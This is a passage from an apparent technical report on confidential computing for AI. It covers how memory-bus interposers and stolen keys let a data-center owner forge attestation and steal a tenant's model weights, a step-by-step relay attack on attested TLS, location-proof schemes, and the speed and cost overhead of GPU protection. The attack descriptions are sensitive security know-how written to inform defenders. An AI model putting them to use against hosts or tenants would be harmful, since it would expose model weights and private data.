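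The nonce doesn't prevent this, because nothing in the two reports ties the GPU to the CPU. A CPU's attestation also doesn't identify who operates the machine, as Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*. Developers can partly close this gap by accepting only particular chips or by asking for proof of where a machine is.

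NVIDIA also has no quick fix for the attack. The GPU in step 4 works properly, its report is true and nobody has stolen its key, so NVIDIA has no certificate to revoke. Intel could revoke the stolen PCK, but only if it found out about the theft.

### Reading the GPU's own memory

None of the four attacks read data from a GPU's memory. An H100's memory would be a more valuable target than the CPU's because it is unencrypted, so an attacker who tapped the wiring could read the data without a dictionary. Jain and colleagues say that encrypting this memory would slow every access too much, since the GPU rereads the weights on each pass through the model.

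The wiring is much harder to reach, though, because it is inside the chip package, and Gu and colleagues think an attacker who opened the package would probably destroy it. The attacker would also have to keep the GPU running throughout, because this kind of memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

An owner with full custody of the GPUs can afford to ruin some while learning to attack the GPU package. Expert judgments that an attack is too difficult also deserve some caution, because the accepted price for tapping main memory was at least 170 times too high. However, making a known attack cheaper differs from inventing a new one, and attacking the GPU package probably still requires a specialized laboratory.

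An owner has little reason to try it while the CVM's memory offers an easier route.

### The prospects for a repair

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through a microcode update. They expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. Sakurai similarly writes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

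Intel's stronger mode, called Cryptographic Integrity, stores a check value of about 28 bits with each line of memory, so someone who alters a line at random has roughly a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the check. The value takes up space that the memory normally uses to correct errors, which makes the server somewhat less reliable. Even in this mode, Intel lists no protection against physical replay. The mode also doesn't stop TEE.fail, because that attack only reads memory traffic and doesn't alter it.

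The WireTap paper recommends that software add random data to each block before the processor encrypts it, which makes dictionaries less useful. Intel warns that adding randomness once only makes the dictionary bigger, and that a program has to change the random data at every write to get much benefit, which takes extra memory. Developers could do this in their own encryption code, but only Intel can change the enclave that holds the PCK.

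Soldering the memory to the motherboard would remove the slot that all four attacks relied on, but none of the researchers tested a machine built that way. The best discussion of this defense is in the reader comments on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). One reader predicts that attackers would clip a probe onto the memory chips' pins instead. Another says that a remote tenant has no good way to check that a server's memory is soldered. Blog comments are weak evidence, but both points seem right. Soldering would probably make an attack slower and riskier for a technician without stopping an owner with a laboratory.

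The same uncertainty applies to NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, where every bus carries encrypted traffic. Intel and AMD servers also encrypted their memory traffic, so encryption alone does not remove the uncertainty. The answer depends on whether Vera's encryption produces a different ciphertext each time the processor writes the same value.

Attackers have also obtained some of these secrets without opening the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, from May 2026, describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP, that extracts the root secret behind AMD's attestation keys. Anyone with that secret can forge the chip's attestation reports, as the TEE.fail researchers did for Intel's. The paper also describes fault injection against AMD's security processor, which requires opening the server, as the most direct way to break SEV-SNP.

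### The manufacturers' replies

Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research does not change the company's earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD "does not plan to provide mitigations" for this reason. Both companies had ruled Battering RAM out of scope a month earlier. At that time, Intel advised customers to protect their machines physically and noted that the memory encryption on some Xeons can provide additional protection.

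The vendors' position is consistent with their documentation, which excluded these physical attacks long before anyone demonstrated them. But AMD did fix BadRAM, even though that attack usually starts with physical access to a memory module. Asad and colleagues see the fix as a sign that AMD has begun to exclude fewer physical attacks. Another possible explanation is that firmware could fix BadRAM but can't fix the others.

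NVIDIA's position is more awkward because its 2025 white paper promises protection against interposers on DDR memory. Two months later, TEE.fail used an interposer to defeat a system that relied on NVIDIA's attestation. NVIDIA can fairly say that its GPU and keys were not compromised, but it cannot keep its promise unless Intel and AMD protect against interposers, which both have declined to do. Until their processors change, tenants should rely only on the narrower protection that Intel and AMD promise.

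Schneier answers the scope argument by saying that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Many customers believe they are buying this protection, although the specifications, which few of them read, exclude it.

### The guards work for the owner

Defenders of confidential computing usually answer that cloud data centers are well guarded. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's as having armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control. A stranger is very unlikely to reach a server there and attach an interposer. The paper adds that only this security protects the attestation keys from a cheap, quick attack, and calls it reasonable to rely on against most threats.

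The developer in the example, however, is worried about the company that hires the guards, not about strangers. At Colossus 1, SpaceX presumably decides who may enter the server halls, what they may carry and who watches the recordings. If SpaceX wanted a rival's weights, its guards would let its engineers in.

AMD's design trusts this company to host the hardware but not to run the hypervisor. Rezabek (2026) makes the same division and notes that in conventional clouds the two roles typically belong to one company, or to several bound by legally enforceable contracts.

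The division makes sense against some attackers. A hacker who takes over the hypervisor remotely can't install an interposer. A dishonest administrator may not be allowed into the building, and a technician who is allowed in may not have the host's password. TEE.fail needs both kinds of access, so keeping those jobs separate protects a company against any one employee, but not against a decision by its own management, which can assign both jobs to the same team.

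A better argument for trusting the owner is that it would get caught if it attacked its tenants. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls an interposer attack "loud" because many people would know about it and any of them might talk. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, an engineer who worked on confidential computing at Google. Glaze thinks that removing the host from the list of trusted parties is the wrong goal, and that a cloud company won't steal from its customers because a single whistleblower could destroy its business.

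This is a good reason to think that a large cloud company won't try. But the attack may be quieter than the argument assumes:

- **It can happen elsewhere.** A PCK from one server can sign reports on any computer. The owner could therefore do the physical work once, in a private room, with a few trusted engineers. After that the theft is a matter of software, and nobody has to touch the tenant's servers.
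- **It may look like maintenance.** Memory modules fail, and staff replace them. KU Leuven names data-center maintenance staff among the people who could carry out Battering RAM, and says that the attack leaves no trace.
- **It can begin before delivery.** The Battering RAM researchers also list attackers who alter memory modules during manufacture or shipping. The owner buys the modules, and the tenant never sees them.

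The risk to their reputation deters some machine owners from stealing tenants' models more than it deters others. Google Cloud has thousands of customers who would leave if it were caught. A company that has one or two very large tenants and is mainly interested in its own competing model has fewer customers to lose and more to gain from a tenant's model weights. It would still face lawsuits and perhaps prosecution, which in most cases probably protect tenants more than memory encryption does.

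A government could also pressure the owner. The same assessment cites national security letters, which are US demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The assessment suggests that such a letter could secretly get an attacker everything. That seems overstated, since a demand for records is very different from an order to wiretap a server's memory. But KU Leuven does take state surveillance seriously as a possible use of Battering RAM, and a government with the owner's cooperation wouldn't need to get past any guards.

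Researchers have responded to TEE.fail mostly by trying to prove that a machine is in a well-run data center. Under Sakurai's proposal, the organization that manages a server signs a certificate for the server's processor, so that an attacker can't pass off a machine in a basement as one of Google's. The proposal explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines, and makes the organization responsible for keeping them out. A developer renting from a competitor would therefore rely on that competitor's own certificate.

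## What a valid attestation leaves unproved

A valid attestation shows that approved software is running on a genuine chip, but not which machine is at the other end of the tenant's connection, where that machine is, or who has opened its case. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of Google's boot firmware for confidential VMs, which is public. Anyone can run it on a TDX machine in a basement and get a report that looks exactly like one from Google's data center.

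A better protocol can tie the report to the connection. Location and custody are harder to prove, because somebody has to vouch for them.

### Attested TLS and diversion attacks

Customers usually connect to a server through TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Ordinarily, the server identifies itself with a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms that a key belongs to a particular name, such as a company's web address. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the customer can also check the server's software.

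*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two designs, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft submitted to the IETF. Both send the attestation report in place of the usual certificate, so the customer learns what the server is running but no longer whose server it is.

A valid attestation doesn't rule out a diversion attack. Suppose a hospital rents a CVM in Frankfurt to run a diagnostic model. An attacker who controls part of the network starts an identical CVM in a laboratory and redirects the hospital's connection there. The attestation report passes because the chip is genuine and the software is the same. The attacker can then put an interposer on the laboratory machine and try to extract the patient records. Requiring an ordinary certificate as well as the report should stop most such attacks, provided the attacker's copy of the CVM can't get the certificate's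 private key.

In a relay attack, the customer's connection ends at the attacker's computer, which may have no TEE, and the attacker passes along a report from a genuine CVM elsewhere.

### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, used ProVerif, a program that analyzes protocols mathematically, to look for relay attacks. Researchers give ProVerif the rules that an honest client and server follow. The program assumes that encryption can't be broken without the key, but that an attacker can read, block, change and resend any message. It then tries to prove that no sequence of messages can violate a stated goal. This method, called formal verification, finds flaws in a protocol's design but not mistakes in a product's code.

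Suppose a client accepts a report *e* on a connection with secret *x*, and a server produced *e* on a connection with secret *y*. The goal was:

*Client(e, x) ∧ Server(e, y) ⇒ x = y*

The report must come from the connection the client is using. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the genuine CVM, and the two connections have different secrets, so a design that meets this requirement would expose the attack.

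The team checked this goal for three secrets that TLS creates in turn: the Diffie-Hellman secret, the key that encrypts the end of the handshake (the opening exchange of messages), and the key that encrypts the data sent afterwards. The last key matters most because it protects the customer's prompts or the key to a model's weights.

All the designs they tested produce the report during the handshake. They differ in what the CVM puts into the report to tie it to the connection. The researchers tested seven possibilities, which Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, match to products and drafts:

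| | What the report contains | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's random number from the TLS handshake | Meta's original design |
| 2 | A separate random number for attestation | None named |
| 3 | A value computed from the client's first message | None named |
| 4 | The server's public key | None named |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | None named |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
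| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | An earlier version of the IETF draft |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks. Van Lare (2026) attributes this to timing in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*. The CVM has to send its report before the data key exists, so the report can't include anything derived from that key.

The attack is easiest when the report contains only a random number, as in Meta's original design:

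1. The client sends its random number to what it believes is a CVM.
2. The attacker intercepts it and sends the same number to a genuine CVM.
3. The CVM returns a signed report containing the number.
4. The attacker gives the client this report and completes the handshake with its own key.
5. The client checks the report, accepts it and encrypts its data for the attacker.

The attacker doesn't have to break into anything. But if the report also contains the server's public key, step 4 fails unless the attacker has the matching private key, which is inside the CVM. The attacker could obtain it through a side channel, a software bug or a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues add that poor random numbers might make the key predictable. They cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while signaling success, but they don't claim that it broke any attested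 TLS product.

### How serious is the flaw?

The published vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, is in Cocos AI, a platform for running AI on sensitive data inside CVMs. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected and gives the flaw a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

The platform's developers, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, accepted the finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, they concede that their reports have no cryptographic link to the connection's secrets, but stress that an attacker must both intercept the connection and get the private key out of the TEE. They write that the protocol is secure if the key stays there.

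Sardar and colleagues are more pessimistic. They compare the score of 7.5 with 5.3 for BadRAM and 5.9 for the FABRICKED attack, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is unreliable. TEE.fail has no score because Intel and AMD consider it out of scope, yet it is plainly worse for a tenant than many flaws that have one.

Still, the developers' two conditions are less reassuring when the attacker owns the data center. The owner already carries the tenant's traffic, so it needs only the private key, which needn't come from the server the tenant meant to reach. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) describes a related flaw in Contrast, a system for running containers in CVMs. An attacker who extracted secrets from any one TEE machine could use them to impersonate a different server,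 however well guarded that server was.

Coding mistakes can make the attack even easier. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed two more flaws, both rated 9.1. One let its software accept AMD reports even when the field that should tie them to the connection was empty.

Among the other affected parties, the Consortium archived its project in July 2026, and the IETF draft's authors withdrew it the next day. In September, Privasys, another affected developer, switched to attesting after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues wrote that month that Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which serves WhatsApp. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Private Processing without finding the relay attack, and Miladinovic and colleagues note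 that the review didn't use formal methods.

The key release described earlier is more secure than these products because the key service encrypts the key so that only the attested CVM can decrypt it, no matter who relays the messages. This protection fails if the CVM's private key leaks or the owner can forge reports, as in TEE.fail.

Van Lare, whose company Anjuna sells confidential computing software, recommends a similar order for other connections: attest the CVM, give it a secret, then use the secret to set up the connection. This stops simple relaying. But a genuine TDX server in somebody's laboratory can also attest, so Van Lare's claim that an impostor machine with identical software would never receive the secret "because it could not attest" is wrong for such a machine.

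### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend that developers move to post-handshake attestation. The client and the CVM first finish the handshake, so both have the data key. Each derives a check value from the connection's secrets, and the CVM puts its value into the report.

Suppose an attacker is between the client and the CVM. The client's connection to the attacker has the value 58, and the attacker's connection to the CVM has the value 91. The CVM's report contains 91, which doesn't match the client's 58, so the client rejects it. The attacker can't change the number in the report without invalidating the signature.

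The client has to wait for the report before sending its data, which takes another round of messages. In 2024, Sardar saw this delay as a reason to attest during the handshake instead, and called that approach highly secure. The later analysis overturned this view. Sardar and colleagues now also argue that most customers need to repeat the attestation while a connection is open, so they need the post-handshake step anyway.

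A smaller change would keep attestation inside the handshake but tie the report to the handshake key. Miladinovic and colleagues planned to adopt this change first and explore post-handshake attestation later. Sardar and colleagues doubt that any design of this kind can tie the report to the data key.

Post-handshake attestation shows that the connection ends in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) that produced the report, but that CVM could still be in a laboratory. An owner with a stolen Intel signing key could also write the value 58 into a forged report.

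### Proving where a machine is

Several groups have designed ways to tie a report to a known organization's premises.

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) comes from Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the motherboard that records hashes of the software a machine starts with. Cloud companies can also give each virtual machine a software version of this chip. The cloud company signs a certificate for the TPM, and the check then works like this:

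1. The CVM produces its usual report, which includes hashes of its startup software and a hash of the TPM's signing key.
2. The TPM signs its own record of the same startup software.
3. The verifier checks that the two records match, that the TPM's key is the one in the CVM's report, and that the cloud company certified the TPM.

DCEA is meant to stop an attacker from combining a report from a machine in a basement with a TPM signature from a real data center. Rezabek and colleagues built it on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. They also proved mathematically that it works against malicious host software, assuming the cloud company protects the hardware. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which measures the CVM's software only at launch.

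Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the certificate scheme proposed after TEE.fail, does not use the TPM. Every processor has a unique ID, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate. The organization that manages the server reads this ID and signs a certificate for it, and the verifier checks that the IDs match. Sakurai measured about 5 milliseconds of extra delay, while obtaining a TPM signature for DCEA takes 300 to 550 milliseconds.

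The ID also limits what an attacker can do with a stolen signing key. Intel's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from, so an attacker who steals a key from a basement machine can imitate only that machine. If the verifier accepts only certified processors, it will reject the forged report.

Other schemes differ mainly in who vouches for the machine:

| Scheme | What ties the report to a place | Who vouches |
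|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The server's TPM | The cloud company |
| TEE Anchor | The processor's ID | The organization that manages the server |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | A processor ID that a factory reset replaces | The server's owner |
| AMD's VLEK | A signing key reserved for one cloud company | AMD and the cloud company |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A shared register of processor IDs | Members who inspect machines and vote on them |
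| Contrast's list of approved machines | The processor's ID | The customer |

### When the owner does the vouching

Most of these schemes protect a user from an unknown host by having a known company vouch for the machine. For example, someone using a small start-up's chatbot could confirm that the chatbot runs in Google's data center and that the start-up can't attach an interposer.

A developer who rents from a competitor, by contrast, wants protection from the data center's owner. Anthropic would learn nothing new from a SpaceX certificate that a server is in SpaceX's data center, because SpaceX is the company it would want protection from. Rezabek and colleagues rely on the provider's concern for its reputation and treat the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", which a company with a competing model is not.

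The certificates still have some value, because they could stop a rogue employee from diverting a connection to a machine at home. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach argue in *Mind the Gap* that the certificates also make the provider accountable. A false signed statement would presumably help a tenant in court.

Neither benefit prevents the owner from stealing the weights. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a colluding operator could carry a certified machine out of the building, and it would keep passing until the certificate expired or somebody updated the inventory. The owner may not need to move the machine. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that takes minutes to install, runs at the full speed of DDR5 memory and lets an attacker forge TDX reports.

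### Custody that the tenant can check

A tenant is better off if someone other than the owner vouches for the machines. The simplest way is for the tenant to keep its own list of approved processors. Edgeless Systems' *The manifest*, the manual for Contrast 1.16, explains how to do this and says the tenant must read each processor's ID from the physical machine, because a remote connection might already lead to a different machine. If the list is empty, Contrast accepts every processor.

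This would stop the owner from using a signing key stolen from a spare server, so the owner would have to attack a server on the list. Listing the GPUs' identities too would stop the owner from using a report from a GPU elsewhere.

But the owner could extract the keys before the tenant makes its list. On Intel machines, a factory reset gives the processor a new ID, so a report forged under the old ID no longer matches. The tenant's staff would need to watch the reset and then record the new ID. At Colossus 1, that could mean visiting about 27,500 servers, if each holds eight GPUs. This is tedious but possible for a company spending billions on the machines.

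After that, somebody has to keep the owner's hands off the hardware:

- **Outside inspectors.** An independent firm could open a sample of servers, look for interposers and sign the certificates in place of the owner. The Proof of Cloud Alliance does something like this for its register, with members as witnesses and tamper-evident radio tags. But an inspection covers one day, and an interposer can go in the next morning and come out before the next visit. Inspectors would need to arrive unannounced or leave cameras behind.
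- **Tenant-owned cages.** The tenant could lock its servers in a separate area with its own guards and cameras. The owner would then have to break in, which is much riskier than sending an engineer to replace a memory module. If the tenant also bought the servers, the owner would have no chance to alter them before delivery. This is probably the strongest option, but it gives up much of the convenience of renting.
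- **Tamper-evident hardware.** Seals can show that someone opened a server, and sensors can erase its keys when the case opens. Seals are useful only if someone the tenant trusts checks them, and ordinary repairs break them too. A sensor's warning has to reach the tenant in a form the owner can't fake, so it would need to be part of the signed attestation report.

These measures work best together, since a seal inside a locked cage gives the owner two things to defeat without leaving a trace.

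Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach suggest a longer-term improvement, physical unclonable functions, which generate a chip's root key from tiny variations in its manufacture. The manufacturer wouldn't have to install the key, so it would have less opportunity to keep a copy. Tenants would then need to trust Intel, AMD and NVIDIA less, but an owner with an interposer could still try to read any secret that a CVM writes to memory.

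## What protection costs in speed and money

Cages, seals and inspectors cost money, while the main drawback of encryption is lost speed. If the slowdown is too large, developers will leave the protection off. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, expect most operators to give up confidentiality if it halves their throughput, the number of tokens their GPUs produce per second. Both work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing, so they have a reason to want the slowdown to look small.

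The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down, because the weights are unencrypted in its memory. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, multiplied large matrices on a protected B300 and reached 99.8 percent of normal speed. The delays come from data and commands entering or leaving the GPU.

### Where the time goes

Copies through the staging buffer are slow because the CPU does its part of the encryption in software. Yin and Wang measured 55.5 gigabytes per second from the CPU to a B300 without protection and 11.3 with it. On B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, so adding threads to a program doesn't help. Small copies are much slower because each copy needs 3 to 6 microseconds of preparation, whatever its size. Copies of 4 kilobytes moved at only 0.13 gigabytes per second.

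Commands are slower too. A program running a language model sends the GPU a stream of short commands, such as an order to multiply two matrices, and confidential mode raises the time to send one from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, answering eight requests at once. Each round of computation, which produces one token per request, took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. They attribute the difference to the roughly 185 commands in each round:

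*185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.28 milliseconds*

A feature called CUDA graphs reduces this slowdown by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per round, protection made each round 2.41 times as long, but only 4 percent longer when the whole round was recorded as one graph.

Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown more to small copies than to commands. They profiled the serving program vLLM on a B300 and traced nearly all the slowdown to 1,138 small copies, which took 44 times as long as usual. They also found that one of vLLM's optimizations slows it down in confidential mode. The optimization normally lets vLLM copy new tokens back to the CPU while it prepares the next round, but in confidential mode vLLM has to wait for the copy to finish, and the GPU sits idle. Turning the optimization off raised throughput from 3,550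 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 on an unprotected GPU. Both explanations may be right, since the two teams tested different models under different loads.

Confidential computing also slows communication between GPUs when a model is spread over several of them. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured 10 to 18 percent less bandwidth with encrypted NVLink, and the delay for a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Encryption may not be the main cause of that delay. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found almost the same extra delay on H200s, which send their NVLink traffic in plaintext. They suspect the cause is bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware.

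### Why large jobs lose less

A fixed delay matters less when the GPU has more work to do between delays. The extra 2.28 milliseconds added about 50 percent to a 4.51-millisecond round. Handling more requests at once makes each round longer without adding many commands. If a round took 15 milliseconds, the same delay would add only about 15 percent.

Long answers reduce the slowdown for a different reason. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, and its GPUs exchange large intermediate results over the encrypted links. Each token of the answer then needs only a small exchange. When Asad and Grunseid ran the 229-billion-parameter model MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, the loss in throughput fell from 14.4 percent with 256-token answers to 1.1 percent with 2,048-token answers.

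Loading a model doesn't benefit in this way, because it consists mostly of copying. At the speeds Yin and Wang measured, copying 183 gigabytes, about as much as a B200 holds, would take 16 seconds with protection on, instead of 3 with it off. Poorly suited software makes loading much slower. With protection on, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B onto a B300. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader that opens several encrypted channels in parallel.

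### Tests on the H100

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, rented an H100 from Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran Llama2 7B on it with vLLM. Protection reduced throughput by 4.4 to 7.5 percent, and the loss shrank as batches and prompts grew. They compared two types of rented machine rather than switching protection on and off on a single machine, so small hardware differences may have affected the result.

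Protection slowed the server far more in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), because the server kept changing models. One H100 took turns running three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with room for only one at a time. The server handled 45 to 70 percent more requests without protection, so protection reduced throughput by 31 to 41 percent. With a 40-second deadline, the protected server answered about half of its requests in time and the unprotected one about 70 percent. Once a model was loaded, both processed requests at the same rate.

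Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) later found a substantial loss even without swapping, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They sent requests at a fixed rate to an H100 on Google's cloud and reported that Mistral-7B lost 15 percent of its throughput and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 17 percent. Under heavier load, Qwen's throughput peaked at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection and about 40 without it, so a developer who tests only under light load could buy too few GPUs. Wang and colleagues didn't profile the system, so it isn't clear why their losses were larger than those on Azure.

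### Blackwell and NVIDIA's "up to 98%"

Asad and Grunseid ran the most carefully controlled of these tests. They used the same server, with eight B200s, and the same disks throughout, and changed only whether the GPUs' confidential mode and Intel TDX were on.

| Task | GPUs | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
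| Answers of 256 tokens | 8 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 14% |
| Serving with standard software | 1 | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Serving with patched software | 1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 8 | Two in-house models, 41 and 43 billion parameters | 10–12% |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 | In-house model, 41 billion parameters | About 20% |

The MiniMax tests used prompts of 1,024 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests. The figures for long answers come from repeated runs, because single runs were unreliable. On eight GPUs, the same setting lost 1.1 percent in one run and 4.8 percent in another. An early test of a different workload wrongly showed a loss of 16 percent; after a clean restart, the loss was 2 percent.

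The patches account for most of the difference between the two single-GPU serving rows. They move the copying of new tokens to a separate thread, so the main program can prepare the next round without waiting. Asad and Grunseid note that this change isn't yet standard in the major serving programs, so a tenant who installs one of these programs and turns on protection may well see the 35 percent loss.

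NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of unprotected performance with protection on. In its own tests of Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server, protection reduced performance by 1.0 to 7.5 percent across 14 combinations of load and prompt length, with an average just under 4 percent. The loss was 2 percent or less in only two of them. NVIDIA ran the unprotected server without symmetric memory, an option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs, so the loss compared with a fully tuned server may be larger.

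NVIDIA's average is still good, but it comes from tests with patched software. Yin and Wang measured losses on a single B300 ranging from 1 percent, on a lightly loaded server, to 28 percent. They also found that faster GPUs lose more. In similar setups, the RTX PRO 6000 lost about 10 percent and the much faster B300 lost 26 percent. The faster chip finishes its arithmetic sooner, but the delays that protection adds stay the same, so they take up a larger share of the total time. Unless NVIDIA shortens those delays, the percentage lost could grow with each new generation.

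Training results vary as well. On servers with eight H200s or B300s, Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 18 to 21 percent when they retrained all of a model's weights, and 30 to 32 percent with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so the GPU does less arithmetic between delays. These losses are well above the 10 to 12 percent on B200s, though the models and training software were different.

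All the Blackwell figures come from employees of Phala (Yin and Wang) and Tinfoil (Verma and Drean), two companies that sell confidential computing. They did publish large losses for untuned software, which makes the small losses they report for tuned software more believable. But a company that knows how to tune the software also benefits from showing how much tuning helps.

### The bill for 10,000 GPUs

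Suppose a developer needs as much output as 10,000 unprotected GPUs provide. If protection costs a fraction *x* of each GPU's throughput, the developer needs 10,000 / (1 − *x*) GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000, which gives a rough cost:

| Throughput lost | GPUs needed | Extra GPUs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10,310 | 310 | $9 million |
| 14% | 11,628 | 1,628 | $49 million |
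| 35% | 15,385 | 5,385 | $162 million |

If protection reduces each GPU's speed by 35 percent, doing the same work takes 54 percent more GPUs, because the extra ones are slowed too. A data center the size of Colossus 1, with 220,000 GPUs, would need about 6,800 more to make up for even a 3 percent loss. The costs do not include servers, buildings or electricity.

Wang and colleagues advise setting aside 15 to 25 percent extra capacity for a setup like theirs. They divide the lost throughput by the protected throughput, not the unprotected throughput, so their published gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent are also the percentages of extra GPUs a developer needs to make up the loss.

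Protection can also raise electricity costs. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a protected GPU running the unpatched software used about 29 percent more energy per token. Its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts, but its throughput fell by a larger proportion, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. Asad and Grunseid say that protection doesn't increase energy use, which fits the lower power draw but not the energy used per token with this software.

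For small models with few users, a protected CPU may be cheaper than a protected GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that running Llama2 7B on the GPU cost up to twice as much per token, but the CPU's advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests. Intel, which makes the CPUs, provided hardware for the study.

### Beyond one server

None of these tests used more than eight GPUs. Training a frontier model takes thousands, spread over many servers that constantly exchange results. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin among the supported platforms, but none of the tests covers the 72-GPU Rubin rack. The closest measurement comes from Yin and Wang, who recorded 510 gigabytes per second over NVLink between two protected B300s but had no unprotected figure to compare it with.

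Traffic between servers is likely to be the biggest problem. A network card normally reads a GPU's memory directly through GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 gigabytes per second on this route, compared with 40 without protection. The network connection also needs its own encryption, which can slow traffic further. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, but they expect it to complicate serving systems that read prompts on one machine and write answers on another. Trusted I/O could restore the direct route if both the GPU and the network card support it.

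Predictions about larger systems deserve caution, because an early one was far too pessimistic. For *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote their own encryption software to test training on several protected GPUs, because NVIDIA had not yet released the necessary drivers. On four GPUs, training took 8.68 times as long on average as without protection, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending data in larger pieces cut the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03. NVIDIA's real system was much faster. But Lee and colleagues also warned that CPUs have to encrypt traffic between servers, and the 3-gigabyte limit suggests their concern was justified.

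### Harder debugging and fewer configurations

Protection takes away some of the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow. NVIDIA's Nsight profiler can't trace work on a protected GPU, and the usual GPU timers can report negative times. According to Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA restricts both deliberately to prevent leaks. The bad timings also mislead software that tries several versions of a calculation and keeps the fastest, so NVIDIA has supplied a fix that uses a different clock. DevTools mode restores some of the tools, but not on a machine that has to pass attestation.

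The driver normally shuts down its connection to an idle GPU, according to NVIDIA's operations guide (2025). In confidential mode, this forces a reset that wipes the GPU's memory, so the tenant would have to load the model weights again. NVIDIA tells operators to turn on a setting that keeps the driver running.

The guide rules out several common setups, including splitting one GPU into smaller ones. Hardware, firmware and drivers must match NVIDIA's compatibility list. With older versions of QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, the server needs twice as much memory as its virtual machines can use. Hopper's eight-GPU mode supports only NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*.

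Owners also have less freedom to divide up a server. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software require every GPU on a machine to be in confidential mode. They also require a CVM that uses more than one GPU to take all of them, so a tenant that needs two GPUs in an eight-GPU server has to take all eight. The hardware can be divided more finely, since Yin and Wang ran two tenants at once on a B300 server, each with two GPUs.

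## Where confidential GPUs are in use, and what tenants can check

Several large companies now run AI services on confidential GPUs or similar systems. Most of these services hide users' prompts. Far fewer companies say they use the technology to hide a developer's model weights from the owner of the machines.

| Service | Secret | Kept from | Runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
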